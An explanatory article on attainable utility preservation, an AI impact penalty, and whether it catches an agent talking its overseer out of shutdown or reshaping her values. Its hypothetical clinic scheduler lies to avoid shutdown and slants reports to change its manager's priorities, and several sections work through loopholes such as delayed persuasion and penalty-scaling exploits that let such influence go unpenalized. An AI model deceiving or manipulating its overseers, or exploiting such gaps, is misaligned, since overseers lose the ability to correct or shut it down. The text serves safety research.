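# Attainable utility preservation and manipulation: why it penalizes talking an overseer out of shutdown but can miss changes to the overseer's values

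## What attainable utility preservation measures

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method for limiting how much an artificial agent changes the world. The designer subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward whenever an action changes how well the agent could achieve goals afterwards, compared with doing nothing. Alex Turner proposed the method in *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), a post on the forum LessWrong, and developed it in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The thesis reports that agents with the penalty behaved conservatively and kept options open in gridworlds (small board-like simulations) and in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, though neither setting included anyone the agent could persuade.

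Outside such simulations, there is usually an overseer, meaning a person or group able to shut the agent down or correct it. An agent that can communicate can influence its overseer. AUP penalizes some of this influence but may not penalize the rest at all. Which influence it penalizes depends on exactly what the penalty measures.

### Values, actions and doing nothing

Attainable utility preservation uses the formal setting of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. At each step the agent is in a state *s*, picks an action *a* and receives a reward R(s, a). The next state *s′* depends on *s* and *a*, and often also on chance. Later rewards count for less. Each is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so a reward two steps away is multiplied by γ².

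Two quantities follow. The optimal value of a state, V\*(s), is the largest expected total of discounted rewards that the agent could collect from that state if it chose the best action at every step from then on. The optimal value of an action, Q\*(s, a), is the same total when the agent takes action *a* first and acts optimally afterwards:

Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[V\*(s′)]

V\*(s) = the largest Q\*(s, a) over all available actions

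E[ ] is the average over the states that might come next. Attainable utility, which V\* and Q\* express, is the expected value an agent could obtain for a given goal from a given situation if it acted optimally from then on, whether or not it actually will. Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* illustrates this with money, distinguishing the dollars someone has now from the additional dollars that person could get within a year by acting optimally.

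Each goal has its own attainable utility. A robot with a full battery and an open door has high attainable utility for many goals, but locking it in a cupboard would make its attainable utility low for nearly all of them. Daniel Filan, introducing Turner on his podcast AXRP (2021), described the research as analysing AI agents "via the lens of the range of goals they can achieve".

To turn this into a penalty, Turner needs a reference point, and he uses the no-op, written ∅: the action of doing nothing. The penalty for an action is the change in attainable utility that it brings about relative to the no-op, multiplied by a penalty weight λ that sets how heavily such changes count against reward. (The published versions differ in which goals they count and in whether losses count as well as gains.)

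In a toy case from the 2018 post, an agent stands near a bucket of paint and a closet with a one-way door. Turner measures the agent's ability to achieve four goals: having a certain square painted, having it unpainted, being in the closet, and being outside it. After a no-op, all four are still attainable. Knocking over the bucket rules out having the square unpainted. Entering the closet rules out two goals, being outside and having the square painted, because the agent can never come out again or reach the paint. With equal weights, the penalty for entering the closet is therefore twice the penalty for spilling the paint. An agent whose task is to paint the square knocks over the bucket, accepts the smaller penalty, and does nothing further.

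AUP measures change against the abilities the agent would have if it did nothing, even where those are much smaller than its current abilities. A LessWrong reader asked Turner whether AUP would favour an agent seizing control from humans who were about to put it in a box, since the box would reduce its abilities and seizing control would preserve them. Turner replied that it would do the opposite. If the agent ends up in the box by default, then the no-op leads to the box, and preventing this incurs the heavy penalty. The same reasoning applies when the default is shutdown.

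These definitions assume the agent picks actions by comparing their expected values. A neural network trained with rewards may not work that way internally, so results about AUP are primarily about idealized maximizers.

### Why Turner proposed it

AUP is meant to address the problem that designers rarely manage to write down everything they want. If a factory robot is rewarded only for crossing the floor quickly, nothing in the reward discourages it from knocking over a stack of pallets on the way. A more capable robot would find more shortcuts of this kind. Turner compares this to overfitting, in which a statistical model follows its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. In this comparison, the agent overfits the world to an incomplete goal.

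Turner's proposal leaves the agent's goal imperfect rather than trying to write a better one, and limits how much the agent may change what can be achieved. He hoped that even a highly intelligent agent with the wrong goal would then do "small (bad) things instead of big (bad) things". If a wide range of goals stays about as attainable as before, the goal the designers should have written probably stays attainable too, even though nobody has identified it. The designers can then notice the mistake and fix it. The right goal may still become unattainable, because a chosen set of goals can be insensitive to what matters.

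An action can lower or raise attainable utility. Turning the planet into paperclips lowers it for other goals by using up matter and energy they would require. Acquiring money or computing power, or getting out of reach of an off switch, raises it for almost any goal. Turner calls this gaining power, and it worries safety researchers because an agent needs no hostile goal to pursue it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) argues that an agent can achieve more of almost any goal by continuing to operate, so it has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown. The paper's examples of how a sufficiently capable agent could do this include disabling the shutdown code and psychologically manipulating the programmers into not pressing the shutdown button.

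A rise in attainable utility is therefore a usable sign that an agent has gained power, and a designer can penalize that rise without listing forbidden acts. In a later review of his 2018 post, written under his forum name TurnTrout, Turner argued that unless an agent's goal is "evil", it seems to have reason to hurt people only to become more able to achieve its own ends. He concluded that the agent should penalize itself for becoming more able. The argument relies on the conjecture that an agent with no reason to gain power has no reason to do serious harm, and in 2018 Turner said he was not claiming that AUP was already safe for artificial general intelligence.

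Soares and colleagues had earlier doubted a different kind of penalty, one that explicitly penalizes deception and manipulation. They argued that an agent that still has an incentive to mislead its programmers would search for ways to do so that fall outside the penalty's definitions. AUP avoids this problem because it does not define manipulation. For the same reason, it penalizes manipulation only when it changes attainable utility.

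### The agent's abilities as a stand-in for ours

Turner arrived at his idea of impact by thinking about people. Intuitively, a bad impact reduces our ability to achieve our goals, so impact in general is any change in the ability to achieve goals. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner considered measuring what humanity can attain, but decided against it on the grounds that it is complicated and that using the agent's own attainable utility as a proxy gives more desirable behaviour. The formal penalty therefore assumes that the agent's ability to achieve goals approximates ours.

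There were good reasons for the substitution. Turner wanted a "value-agnostic" measure, one that an agent could apply without first learning what people care about. Learning human values is hard, and a safety measure that depends on it fails when the learning fails. An agent that plans already estimates its own prospects, but it would need a model of human beings to measure theirs. Penalizing every change in what people can attain would also discourage the agent from helping them, since helping people changes what they can attain.

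The approximation works well where the agent and the people around it compete for the same thing. An agent that takes over a power station increases its own ability to achieve goals and reduces ours. Disabling an off switch similarly transfers control from the overseer to the agent. In both cases, the penalty measures the agent's gain, so it also reflects the people's loss, even though it contains no information about people.

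Attainable utility preservation works much less well for changes inside a person. Suppose an agent leaves its overseer with the same money, authority and working off switch, and changes only what she wants to use them for. Judged by her original goals, the loss may be large, because she has stopped pursuing them. But the penalty is the difference between two estimates of the agent's prospects, and these are equal because the agent can do exactly what it could before. The penalty treats this kind of manipulation differently from talking her out of shutdown, and the difference starts with the choice to measure the agent's abilities rather than hers.

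### Two kinds of influence on an overseer

The property at stake is usually called corrigibility, an agent's disposition to let people correct it or shut it down without manipulating them. In the longer original definition by Soares and colleagues, a corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct the system, including any new agents it builds. Turner's 2018 post uses a narrower sense, an agent's propensity to accept correction and deactivation. His claim there that AUP increases corrigibility should be read in that narrower sense, since an agent could accept every correction it receives and still have influenced the person who decides whether to issue one.

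Suppose an agent schedules appointments for a medical clinic. After a week of double bookings, the manager decides to switch it off. The agent tells her, falsely, that the old booking system no longer works and that patients will miss urgent appointments, so she leaves it running. This is shutdown-avoiding persuasion, which means influencing an overseer not to shut the agent down when they otherwise would have. Her values have not changed. She still wants a well-run clinic and would still switch off a faulty scheduler if she knew the truth about the old system.

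Now suppose that nobody plans to shut the agent down. Every morning for a year, it sends the manager a report that praises short waiting times and describes long consultations as wasteful. She used to care about patients having time to talk. By the end of the year she cares about speed instead, and when a nurse shows her complaints about rushed visits, she believes them but doesn't mind. This is preference reshaping, which means changing what the overseer values rather than a single decision or a factual belief. If the complaints had changed her mind, the reports would only have given her a false belief that the facts could correct.

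Honest argument differs from both. The agent might show the manager logs proving that a fault in the telephone system caused the double bookings, and she might check the logs and keep the agent on. The outcome is the same as in the first case, but she reached it through true and relevant reasons that she was free to examine and reject. Soares and colleagues allow for this in their model of manipulation, which concerns actions that lower the probability of shutdown while making the agent somewhat worse at its task. They note that some such actions are not manipulative. For example, an agent might put extra effort into making a new subagent corrigible, and this might help convince the programmers that the agent itself is corrigible.

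Honest argument can change values as well as decisions, and it is harder to distinguish from manipulation when it changes values. An Alignment Forum post, *Optimisation in manipulating humans: engineered fanatics vs yes-men*, suggests that a system that learns what people want does so honestly if the values they end up with do not depend sensitively on the values the AI started with. Suppose the clinic's year could be run twice, once with an agent built to favour speed and once with an agent built to favour long consultations. If the manager ends each year agreeing with whichever agent she had, the agent produced her values. If she ends up with the same values both times, they probably came more from her own reflection or experience. Nobody can directly observe this comparison, so the test is more useful for defining the reshaping of values than for detecting it. It also requires information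 about the overseer's final values, which AUP does not collect.

### The claim, and an example to test it with

The claim to test is that AUP penalizes an agent for talking its overseer out of shutdown but can miss changes the agent makes to the overseer's values. It penalizes the persuasion because an agent that stays on can achieve more than one that is off. It can miss the value changes because they need not alter what the agent can achieve. However, a penalty that looks only one step ahead can fail to register persuasion against a shutdown planned for later, and AUP does penalize changing the overseer's values when the new values bring the agent more resources or make its shutdown less likely.

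One numerical example will serve for all of these cases. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each step of work and nothing for a step in which it does something else. The discount factor is 0.9. An agent that can keep working indefinitely is worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

and an agent that has been shut down is worth 0. The zero follows Turner's 2018 convention, under which a deactivated agent can attain nothing. The penalty is λ times any increase in the expected optimal value of the next state, compared with the no-op:

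Penalty = λ · max(0, E[V\*(s′) after the action] − E[V\*(s′) after the no-op])

The numbers are illustrative. They keep the arithmetic easy and come from no experiment.

Since the next state is worth either 10 or 0, the penalty is 10λ times the increase in the probability that the agent is still running one step later. As an example without manipulation, suppose a storm brings a 30% chance that the power fails before the next step and stops the agent for good. The no-op leaves an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. A step of ordinary work leaves the same value, so it carries no penalty, and its total is 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3. The agent could instead spend the step switching to a battery, which removes the risk. This earns nothing now but leads to a state worth 10, for a total of 0.9 × 10 = 9.

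Without a penalty, the agent switches to the battery. Switching raises the expected next-state value from 7 to 10, so with a penalty of 3λ the agent's total drops to 9 − 3λ. Once λ exceeds about 0.57, that total is less than the 7.3 from not switching, and the agent keeps working despite the risk from the storm. Switching to a battery harms no one, but the formula penalizes it as much as any other way of becoming equally likely to survive. The formula has no term for the overseer either, and in this example she can affect the penalty only by changing the probability that the agent is running at the next step.

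## Choosing the form of the penalty

The published versions of AUP differ in which goals they measure, whether they count gains as well as losses, what they compare an action with, and how they scale the penalty. Each of these design choices affects which kinds of influence on an overseer the penalty can detect.

### Whose goals to measure

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured a set of auxiliary rewards. These are goals that nobody asks the agent to pursue, and they serve only to measure changes in what it could achieve. For each auxiliary reward Rᵢ, the agent estimates Qᵢ\*(s, a), its attainable utility for that goal if it takes action *a* now. The penalty adds up the differences from the no-op, whether they are gains or losses:

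Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ\*(s, a) − Qᵢ\*(s, ∅)|

Σᵢ is the sum over all the auxiliary rewards. The agent then maximizes an adjusted reward:

Adjusted reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ\*(s, ∅)

The auxiliary goals do not have to resemble the goal the designers should have written. Turner and his co-authors generated theirs by giving every state a random value between 0 and 1, and found that as few as five were enough in small gridworlds. Their explanation is that attainable utilities for different goals tend to rise and fall together. For example, breaking a machine that makes many kinds of widget makes many goals harder to achieve. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still defines AUP with the same penalty and scaling term.

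In 2020, Turner considered replacing the set of auxiliary rewards with a single survival reward, worth 1 for every step on which the agent is active and 0 otherwise. This reward contains no information about human values, but Turner thought survival was a good proxy for power, because an agent that gathers resources, avoids immediate deactivation or takes over the world can usually expect to stay active for longer.

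He then described a loophole. A very capable agent could build a machine that watches its behaviour and, if the agent ever starts pursuing survival for its own sake, holds its chances of survival to what they were before. The agent can then acquire as much power as it likes for its assigned task. Its attainable utility for the task rises steeply, but the penalty is zero because its attainable utility for survival stays the same. Attainable utility for survival measures how well the agent would do if it pursued survival, and the machine would prevent it from doing better than before.

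Turner's solution was to measure the agent's ability to achieve its own assigned goal, R. An agent cannot become more able to achieve R while its ability to achieve R stays the same, so this particular trick fails. The change also fits his view that an agent seeks power only to serve its own goal. One might object that the agent no longer maximizes R, since it maximizes R minus a penalty. But subtracting a penalty can only lower the total, so whatever limits the agent's attainable R also limits its attainable penalized reward. (Turner noted that the penalized total could still rise as far as that limit, and Stuart Armstrong, another safety researcher, found a different way around the penalty, in which the agent builds a subagent.)

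The choice of goal affects which kinds of influence on people the penalty detects. Suppose the clinic's scheduling agent persuades the manager to pay for more telephone lines. The lines let it book more appointments, but they don't make her any less likely to switch it off. A penalty based on the agent's own reward detects this influence, but one based on a survival reward does not. A penalty based on a random set of goals detects it only to the extent that the lines help or hinder those goals.

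### Gains, losses or both

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a related method, relative reachability, which penalizes an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) separates the choice of what to measure from the choice of which changes to penalize. If *d* is the drop in value compared with the baseline, a designer can penalize max(d, 0), which counts only losses, or |d|, which also counts gains.

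Attainable utility preservation penalizes an agent for becoming more able to achieve goals, as well as for becoming less able. Turner and colleagues penalize gains to discourage the agent from avoiding correction. Suppose a factory robot predicts that it will be shut down if it does nothing, so it hides. It can achieve more running than switched off, so its auxiliary utilities go up. A penalty on losses alone would be zero, even though the robot had made itself harder to correct. Penalizing losses as well as gains gives the robot no reason to switch itself off instead.

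To discourage an agent from talking its overseer out of shutdown, AUP therefore has to penalize gains in attainable utility. Some designers leave gains out because they want to prevent damage. The agent in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) is penalized only for negative effects on its environment.

When Turner switched to the agent's own reward, R, in 2020, he stopped penalizing losses in attainable utility and penalized only gains. An agent pursuing R already has a reason to avoid becoming less able to achieve it. He also did not want to discourage cautious plans, many of which involve giving up some of that ability. Even taking a one-off opportunity for reward lowers attainable utility afterwards, because the opportunity is gone.

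### What to compare an action with

All of these versions compare an action with some alternative course of events, and the designer has to decide when that alternative begins. One option is the starting state, the world as it was before the agent did anything. But the world also changes by itself, so an agent penalized for every difference from the starting state has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands.

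Another option is the inaction baseline, the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted. Turner and his co-authors illustrated its weakness with a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Without the robot, the vase would have been destroyed, so the rescued vase counts as a departure from the baseline for as long as it survives. The robot does best by rescuing the vase, collecting the reward and then disposing of the vase, which researchers call offsetting.

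AUP normally uses the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares acting now with not acting now, starting from the current state. The robot is penalized once for rescuing the vase and has no reason to undo the rescue. The penalty for doing nothing is always zero. The 2019 paper adds that this baseline is meant to account for how other agents in the environment, such as people, respond.

Using inaction as the baseline has problems too. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) argues that doing nothing is not always safe. Turner noticed that if an agent is driving a car, briefly doing nothing may lead to a crash, so the agent is penalized for avoiding it. The baseline also changes with the agent's influence. Once the clinic manager has come to share the agent's opinion of long consultations, she would still share it if the agent then did nothing. Her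 change of mind becomes part of the baseline, and the penalty covers only the agent's further effects.

The designer must also decide how long the period of doing nothing lasts. A one-step comparison sets the action against a single no-op and assumes that the agent acts optimally afterwards. A rollout comparison sets the action followed by several no-ops against doing nothing throughout. For a rollout of *k* steps, the change in attainable utility is

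E[V\*(state after *k* steps), if the agent takes *a* and then *k* − 1 no-ops] − E[V\*(state after *k* steps), if it takes *k* no-ops]

and setting *k* = 1 gives the one-step comparison.

Suppose the storm from the worked example, which has a 30% chance of stopping the agent for good, is two steps away. If the agent switches to the battery immediately, its next state is worth 10. If it does nothing for one step, it can still switch just in time, so its next state is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The one-step comparison therefore gives a gain of 1, which is only the value lost by delaying the switch. A two-step rollout compares a protected agent, worth 10, with one that has gone through the storm unprotected, worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, and gives a gain of 3.

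Similarly, in an off-switch gridworld, an agent using the one-step comparison disabled its off switch, while an agent using rollouts did not. But rollouts require a model of the environment that can predict what follows several steps of inaction, whereas the agent can learn the one-step Q-values from experience alone.

### Immediate reward and scaling

Q\*(s, a) includes the reward for the current step as well as later rewards. This does little harm with auxiliary goals, but with the agent's own goal it penalizes the agent for doing its job. In the original storm example, where the storm is one step away, a step of work has a Q-value of 7.3, as before, and a no-op has one of 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. The difference of 1 is the reward for working. Turner's remedy was to compare only the expected values of the next state. Both are 7 here, so ordinary work carries no penalty.

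Some scaling is necessary because the size of a reward is arbitrary. Multiplying every auxiliary reward by a hundred would not change which actions are best, but it would make an unscaled penalty a hundred times larger. Dividing by the value of the no-op removes this effect. It also gives λ a fairly clear meaning. In the 2019 gridworlds, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary utility to zero. The unscaled penalty then equalled the scaling term, so the agent received 1 − λ for reaching the goal and never finished the task when λ was above 1.

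Turner worried that this denominator would work badly for more capable agents. The value of the no-op grows as an agent becomes more powerful, so the penalty shrinks just when it should matter most. He also thought that the last gains in attainable utility were the dangerous ones. If 1 is the most an agent could attain, it might get from 0.5 to 0.9 by being useful and taking basic security precautions, but getting from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably mean taking power away from people. He therefore divided by V\*(s) − Q\*(s, ∅), the amount the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step instead of taking its best action.

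### Equation 5

These changes produced the fifth equation in Turner's 2020 derivation, usually called equation 5:

Adjusted reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · max(E[V\*(s′) after *a*] − E[V\*(s′) after ∅], 0) / (V\*(s) − Q\*(s, ∅))

- R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for the current step, which the agent keeps in full.
- λ is the penalty weight.
- E[V\*(s′) after *a*] is how much of its own goal the agent can expect to attain from the next state if it takes the action.
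- E[V\*(s′) after ∅] is the same quantity after a single no-op, so this is a one-step comparison with a stepwise baseline.
- max( , 0) removes losses, leaving only gains.
- V\*(s) − Q\*(s, ∅) is the cost of doing nothing for one step. If it is zero, doing nothing is already optimal, and Turner has the agent do nothing.

The worked example uses equation 5 without its denominator. The table applies each stage of the derivation to the original storm. In that storm, Q\*(s, ∅) is 6.3 and V\*(s) is 9, which is the value of switching to the battery.

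| Form of the penalty | Ordinary work | Switching to the battery | Agent switches itself off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival reward, gains and losses, divided by the no-op's value | 0 | 0.37λ | 0.86λ |
| Own reward, gains and losses, divided by the no-op's value | 0.16λ | 0.43λ | 1.00λ |
| Own reward, ignoring immediate reward, gains and losses, divided by the no-op's value | 0 | 0.48λ | 1.11λ |
| Own reward, ignoring immediate reward, gains and losses, divided by the cost of inaction | 0 | 1.11λ | 2.59λ |
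| Equation 5 (gains only) | 0 | 1.11λ | 0 |
| Equation 5 without its denominator | 0 | 3λ | 0 |

Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, pointed out that ignoring immediate reward is safe only if it is safe for the agent to pursue reward one step at a time. Suppose the clinic rewards its scheduler according to how satisfied the manager says she is each day. The scheduler could manipulate her with a comforting lie. If the lie raises today's score without changing the reward the scheduler can expect later, it earns full reward under equation 5 and no penalty.

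The denominator creates a loophole of its own. A reader of Turner's proposal pointed out that if an extremely good action is available now, other actions that raise future reward carry only a small penalty. In the storm, suppose the agent could also take a one-off job that gives a reward of 27 and leaves its prospects the same as a no-op would. The cost of inaction, which is the denominator, rises from 2.7 to 27. The penalty for switching to the battery then falls from 1.11λ to 0.11λ, although the switch protects the agent exactly as much as before. Turner replied that designers could limit the effect by bounding the reward, and could run experiments to look for odd incentives like this one.

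Turner planned to choose λ by starting with a large value and lowering it until the agent did something useful. This avoids catastrophe only if catastrophic plans receive a much larger penalty than acceptable ones. He suggested a factor of at least ten between the penalty for a catastrophic plan and the penalty for the most impactful plan the designers would want.

### Objections to measuring the agent's own goal

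Krakovna and Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, both argued against the own-reward form when Turner published it. Krakovna thought it set the task directly against the penalty, since the agent is rewarded for achieving R and penalized for becoming able to achieve it. She expected the agent either to do nothing or simply to optimize R, depending on λ, and neither is useful.

Shah worked through the mathematics for a predictable world in which rewards depend only on the current state. Let s′ be the state after the best action and s″ the state after a no-op. The current reward R(s) is the same either way, so the denominator of equation 5 is

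V\*(s) − Q\*(s, ∅) = [R(s) + γV\*(s′)] − [R(s) + γV\*(s″)] = γ · [V\*(s′) − V\*(s″)]

This is γ times the numerator. An agent following the best policy for R therefore receives a penalty of λ/γ at every step on which acting is better than doing nothing, however small or large the advantage. (The battery's penalty is 1.11λ in the table for the same reason, since switching and doing nothing both earn no immediate reward.) Shah added up these penalties without discounting them and concluded that the total falls without limit. If they are discounted in the same way as rewards, the total is finite, but the objection largely holds. As long as rewards lie between 0 and 1 and acting is always better than doing nothing, an agent with λ above γ does better by doing nothing forever than by following the best policy for R. This does not rule out a policy between the two, but the penalty no longer separates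 best policies that gain a little power from those that gain a great deal.

A constant denominator avoids this particular result. Shah considered a world that doesn't change when the agent does nothing, and an agent whose actions are never worse than doing nothing. He found that the penalties, added up over time, penalize each state the agent reaches in proportion to how good that state is for R. He compared both forms to satisficing, where an agent accepts a good enough result, and to quantilization, where it picks at random from the better actions instead of always taking the best. He preferred those methods because they are simpler.

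Shah's deeper objection was that the own-reward form is a poor proxy for power. An agent that already plans optimally and predicts the world correctly expects all the power it will later acquire, so carrying out its plan never makes it more able to achieve R than it thought it was. The penalty then depends entirely on the comparison with doing nothing. Auxiliary goals avoid this problem because the agent is not following the best plan for them, so its ability to achieve them changes as it acts. Shah thought that those changes track power well except in strange or adversarial cases. Turner agreed and extended the point to worlds that involve chance, where an optimal agent's expected attainable utility doesn't change on average either. He said this made him more pessimistic about finding a clean formula for not gaining power.

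He still defended the idea behind the formula. A factory owner, he said, can tell a manager to make a lot of paperclips this month without increasing production capacity or upgrading the machines. The manager can plan ahead and prevent problems without becoming more able to make paperclips. Shah replied that the instruction makes sense only because it names specific things the manager must not do. He asked whether it would also forbid repairing a broken machine, making employees work longer, or spreading propaganda that leads other people to hand over their paperclips. Propaganda can get the manager more paperclips without any change to the machines, and the instruction alone doesn't make clear whether this is allowed.

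Krakovna also objected that using the own-reward form means giving up on preventing side effects. She described an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory. If it accidentally lets one escape, it isn't penalized, because the pandemic doesn't make it better at designing viruses. It is penalized for reading biology textbooks, because that does make it better. Turner answered that he had designed the own-reward form for superintelligent agents, and that power-seeking might be the main way such agents cause harm. He argued that an intelligent enough agent would avoid breaking vases as long as people had power over it, because breaking them would get it into trouble. Krakovna doubted this, since pandemics and accidental nuclear war can be catastrophic without anyone taking over the world.

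The experiments do little to settle the dispute. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a suite of Game of Life environments, but they used a single auxiliary reward, counted both gains and losses, and made a one-step comparison. The auxiliary reward came from a neural network trained to compress what the agent saw into a single number. In the environments with randomly appearing cells, the agent earned 111% of a standard agent's reward and caused 39% of its side effects. On another task it reduced side effects by only about a quarter. Krakovna expected the own-reward form to do badly in SafeLife, and Turner agreed. She said that form had been tested only in the off-switch gridworld, and she proposed another test, in which an agent must, at some setting of λ, put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world.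 The agent would fail if changing λ switched it straight from taking over the world to doing nothing.

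## Testing the penalty on persuasion that prevents shutdown

Suppose the clinic manager has decided to switch off the scheduling agent, and the agent can try to talk her out of it. The worked example shows that AUP penalizes this heavily when the shutdown is imminent, but that one version of the penalty doesn't penalize it at all when the shutdown is slightly further away. Unless stated otherwise, the penalty below is λ times any gain in the expected value of the agent's next state, which is equation 5 without its denominator.

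### A shutdown due after this step

The manager will switch the agent off at the end of the current step unless something changes her mind. If the agent does nothing, its next state is worth 0, because a deactivated agent can't attain anything. If it just does its job, it earns 1 and its next state is also worth 0.

Now let the agent work and, during the same step, tell the manager that patients will miss urgent appointments without it. It expects this to succeed with probability 0.8. If she believes it, it keeps running indefinitely and its next state is worth 10. If she doesn't, she switches it off immediately. The penalty is then:

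- Expected value of the next state after persuasion: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8
- Expected value of the next state after the no-op: 0
- Penalty: λ × (8 − 0) = 8λ

For this calculation, the agent only needs to predict whether the manager will shut it down if it stays silent and how likely she is to do so if it speaks. It doesn't need to know what she values, why she wants it off, or whether its own claim is true.

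The persuasion also has a benefit. The expected value of 8 arrives one step later, so it is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 now. The agent's two options come to:

- Work only: 1
- Work and persuade: 1 + 7.2 − 8λ

With λ = 0.5, persuading the overseer scores 4.2, and the agent does it despite the penalty. Persuasion stops being worthwhile only when λ is above 0.9. AUP can therefore penalize an attempt to avoid shutdown without preventing it.

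The threshold of 0.9 equals the discount factor. A better chance of success doesn't change the threshold, because it raises the benefit and the penalty in the same proportion. The threshold does change if persuasion affects the reward for the current step. If the agent has to stop work to persuade the manager, it gives up a reward of 1, its net benefit falls to 6.2, and persuasion is no longer worthwhile above λ = 0.775. If the manager instead gives the agent an extra reward of 2 for a reassuring conversation, the benefit rises to 9.2 and the threshold to 1.15.

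The threshold also depends on how the designer scales the penalty. With its denominator restored, equation 5 divides the gain of 8 by the loss from doing nothing, which is 8.2 here (8.2 for working and persuading, 0 for the no-op). The penalty shrinks to 0.98λ, and persuasion remains the agent's better choice until λ reaches about 7.4. A weight of 1 would therefore prevent persuasion if the designer omitted the denominator, but not if the designer included it.

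*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) secures shutdown with five separately weighted objectives rather than a single weight: deferring to the overseer, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing the task. The low-impact objective extends AUP to agents that act on beliefs because they can't observe everything. The weights are far enough apart that each objective outweighs all the lower-weighted ones combined, so the agent can't trade deference for more task reward.

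The penalty doesn't depend on whether the agent's claim is true, so it also applies to honest argument. Suppose the agent could instead show the manager the genuine telephone logs, with the same 0.8 chance of preventing shutdown. The penalty would again be 8λ. With λ above 0.9, the agent would withhold the logs, even if the manager would have wanted to see them before deciding. An early commenter on Turner's proposal raised a similar problem with off switches. A shutdown button might be a supervisor's signal, which the agent should respect, or an obstacle, which it should remove. Penalizing every gain in attainable utility discourages the agent from touching the button in both cases.

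### A shutdown due one step later

Now suppose the manager plans to switch the agent off after its next step, so it has two chances to speak to her. Everything else stays the same. The agent can try to persuade her while working, it succeeds with probability 0.8, and she shuts it off immediately if it fails.

If the agent persuades her now, its next state is worth 8, as before. But if it does nothing now, it is still running at the next step and can persuade her then. That next state is worth

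1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2

The one-step comparison is therefore between 8 for persuading now and 8.2 for waiting. Persuading now leaves the agent worse off because, if the attempt fails, it loses a step of work that it could otherwise have been sure of. There is no gain to penalize, so the penalty is zero, and dividing by Equation 5's denominator leaves it at zero.

The agent isn't penalized for the persuasion later either. Once it has persuaded the manager, it stays running at the next step even if it does nothing, and the comparison for that step starts from the situation after the persuasion.

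A two-step rollout gives a different answer. It compares persuading now and doing nothing on the next step with doing nothing on both steps. If the agent persuades the manager, it is still running with probability 0.8, which is worth 8. If it does nothing, the manager has switched it off, which is worth 0. The gain is again 8, so the penalty is 8λ.

The table shows the total value of three plans when λ is 1, a weight high enough to prevent persuasion in the original case. "Persuade next step" means working now and speaking to the manager at the last opportunity.

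| Plan | No penalty | One-step comparison, λ = 1 | Two-step rollout, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never persuade | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Persuade now | 8.2 | 8.2 | 0.2 |
| Persuade next step | 8.38 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

Without a penalty, the agent's best plan is to wait and persuade the manager at the last moment. With the one-step comparison, it speaks to her immediately, because waiting would incur the penalty. This happens at any λ above 0.025, so raising λ further doesn't help. With the two-step rollout, the agent's best plan is to leave her decision alone.

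Turner and colleagues describe the same problem under the name "delayed effects". In their example, the agent shuts down unless it disables its off switch within the first two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is for staying on. Disabling the switch immediately has a value of 1/(1 − γ), and doing nothing for a step first has a value of γ/(1 − γ). With their discount factor of 0.996, these values are 250 and 249. The penalty is the difference between them, 1, although staying on is worth 250 more than being off.

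A rollout solves the problem only if it is long enough. In the clinic example, a shutdown due three steps from now requires a three-step rollout, because after two steps of inaction the agent could still persuade the manager. Turner noted in 2020 that if designers planned to shut an agent down in five minutes, it would incur almost no penalty for preventing this under a single-step comparison. He thought that comparing a week of inaction with acting and then doing nothing for the rest of the week would penalize the standard catastrophe scenarios. The agent would then need to predict a week of the manager's behaviour.

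The original version of AUP, in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, already measured effects beyond a single step by calculating attainable utility after the agent had waited out the rest of its plan. Turner suggested also calculating it immediately after the action, to catch effects that fade. He recognized that with any fixed endpoint, the agent could escape the penalty by delaying an effect until after the period the penalty covers. He called this "impact shunting".

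### An ability the agent already has

The one-step comparison fails because attainable utility measures what the agent could achieve by acting optimally. If its best plan includes a persuasive speech tomorrow, its attainable utility today already includes the value of that speech. Giving the speech uses an ability the agent already has, much as spending money uses existing wealth.

The penalty is different when the agent acquires the ability to persuade the manager. Suppose the shutdown is due after the next step, and the agent has only a 0.5 chance of changing her mind. It could use this step to read her old emails, find out what worries her, and raise its chance to 0.8. Its next state is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 after a no-op and 8.2 after reading the emails, so the one-step comparison gives a penalty of 2.7λ for learning how to persuade her. An agent that was already this persuasive when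 it arrived at the clinic never incurs that penalty.

This is closely related to Shah's objection that an optimal agent in a predictable world never becomes more able than it already expected to be. Suppose, in the first case, where the shutdown is due after this step, that persuasion is certain to work. Before the agent speaks, its best plan is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Afterwards, its situation is still worth 10, so the agent has gained nothing relative to its own expectations by talking its way out of shutdown. The whole penalty of 10λ comes from the comparison with staying silent.

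If the probability of success is 0.8, the agent's prospects rise to 10 or fall to 0, but their average is still the 8 it expected.

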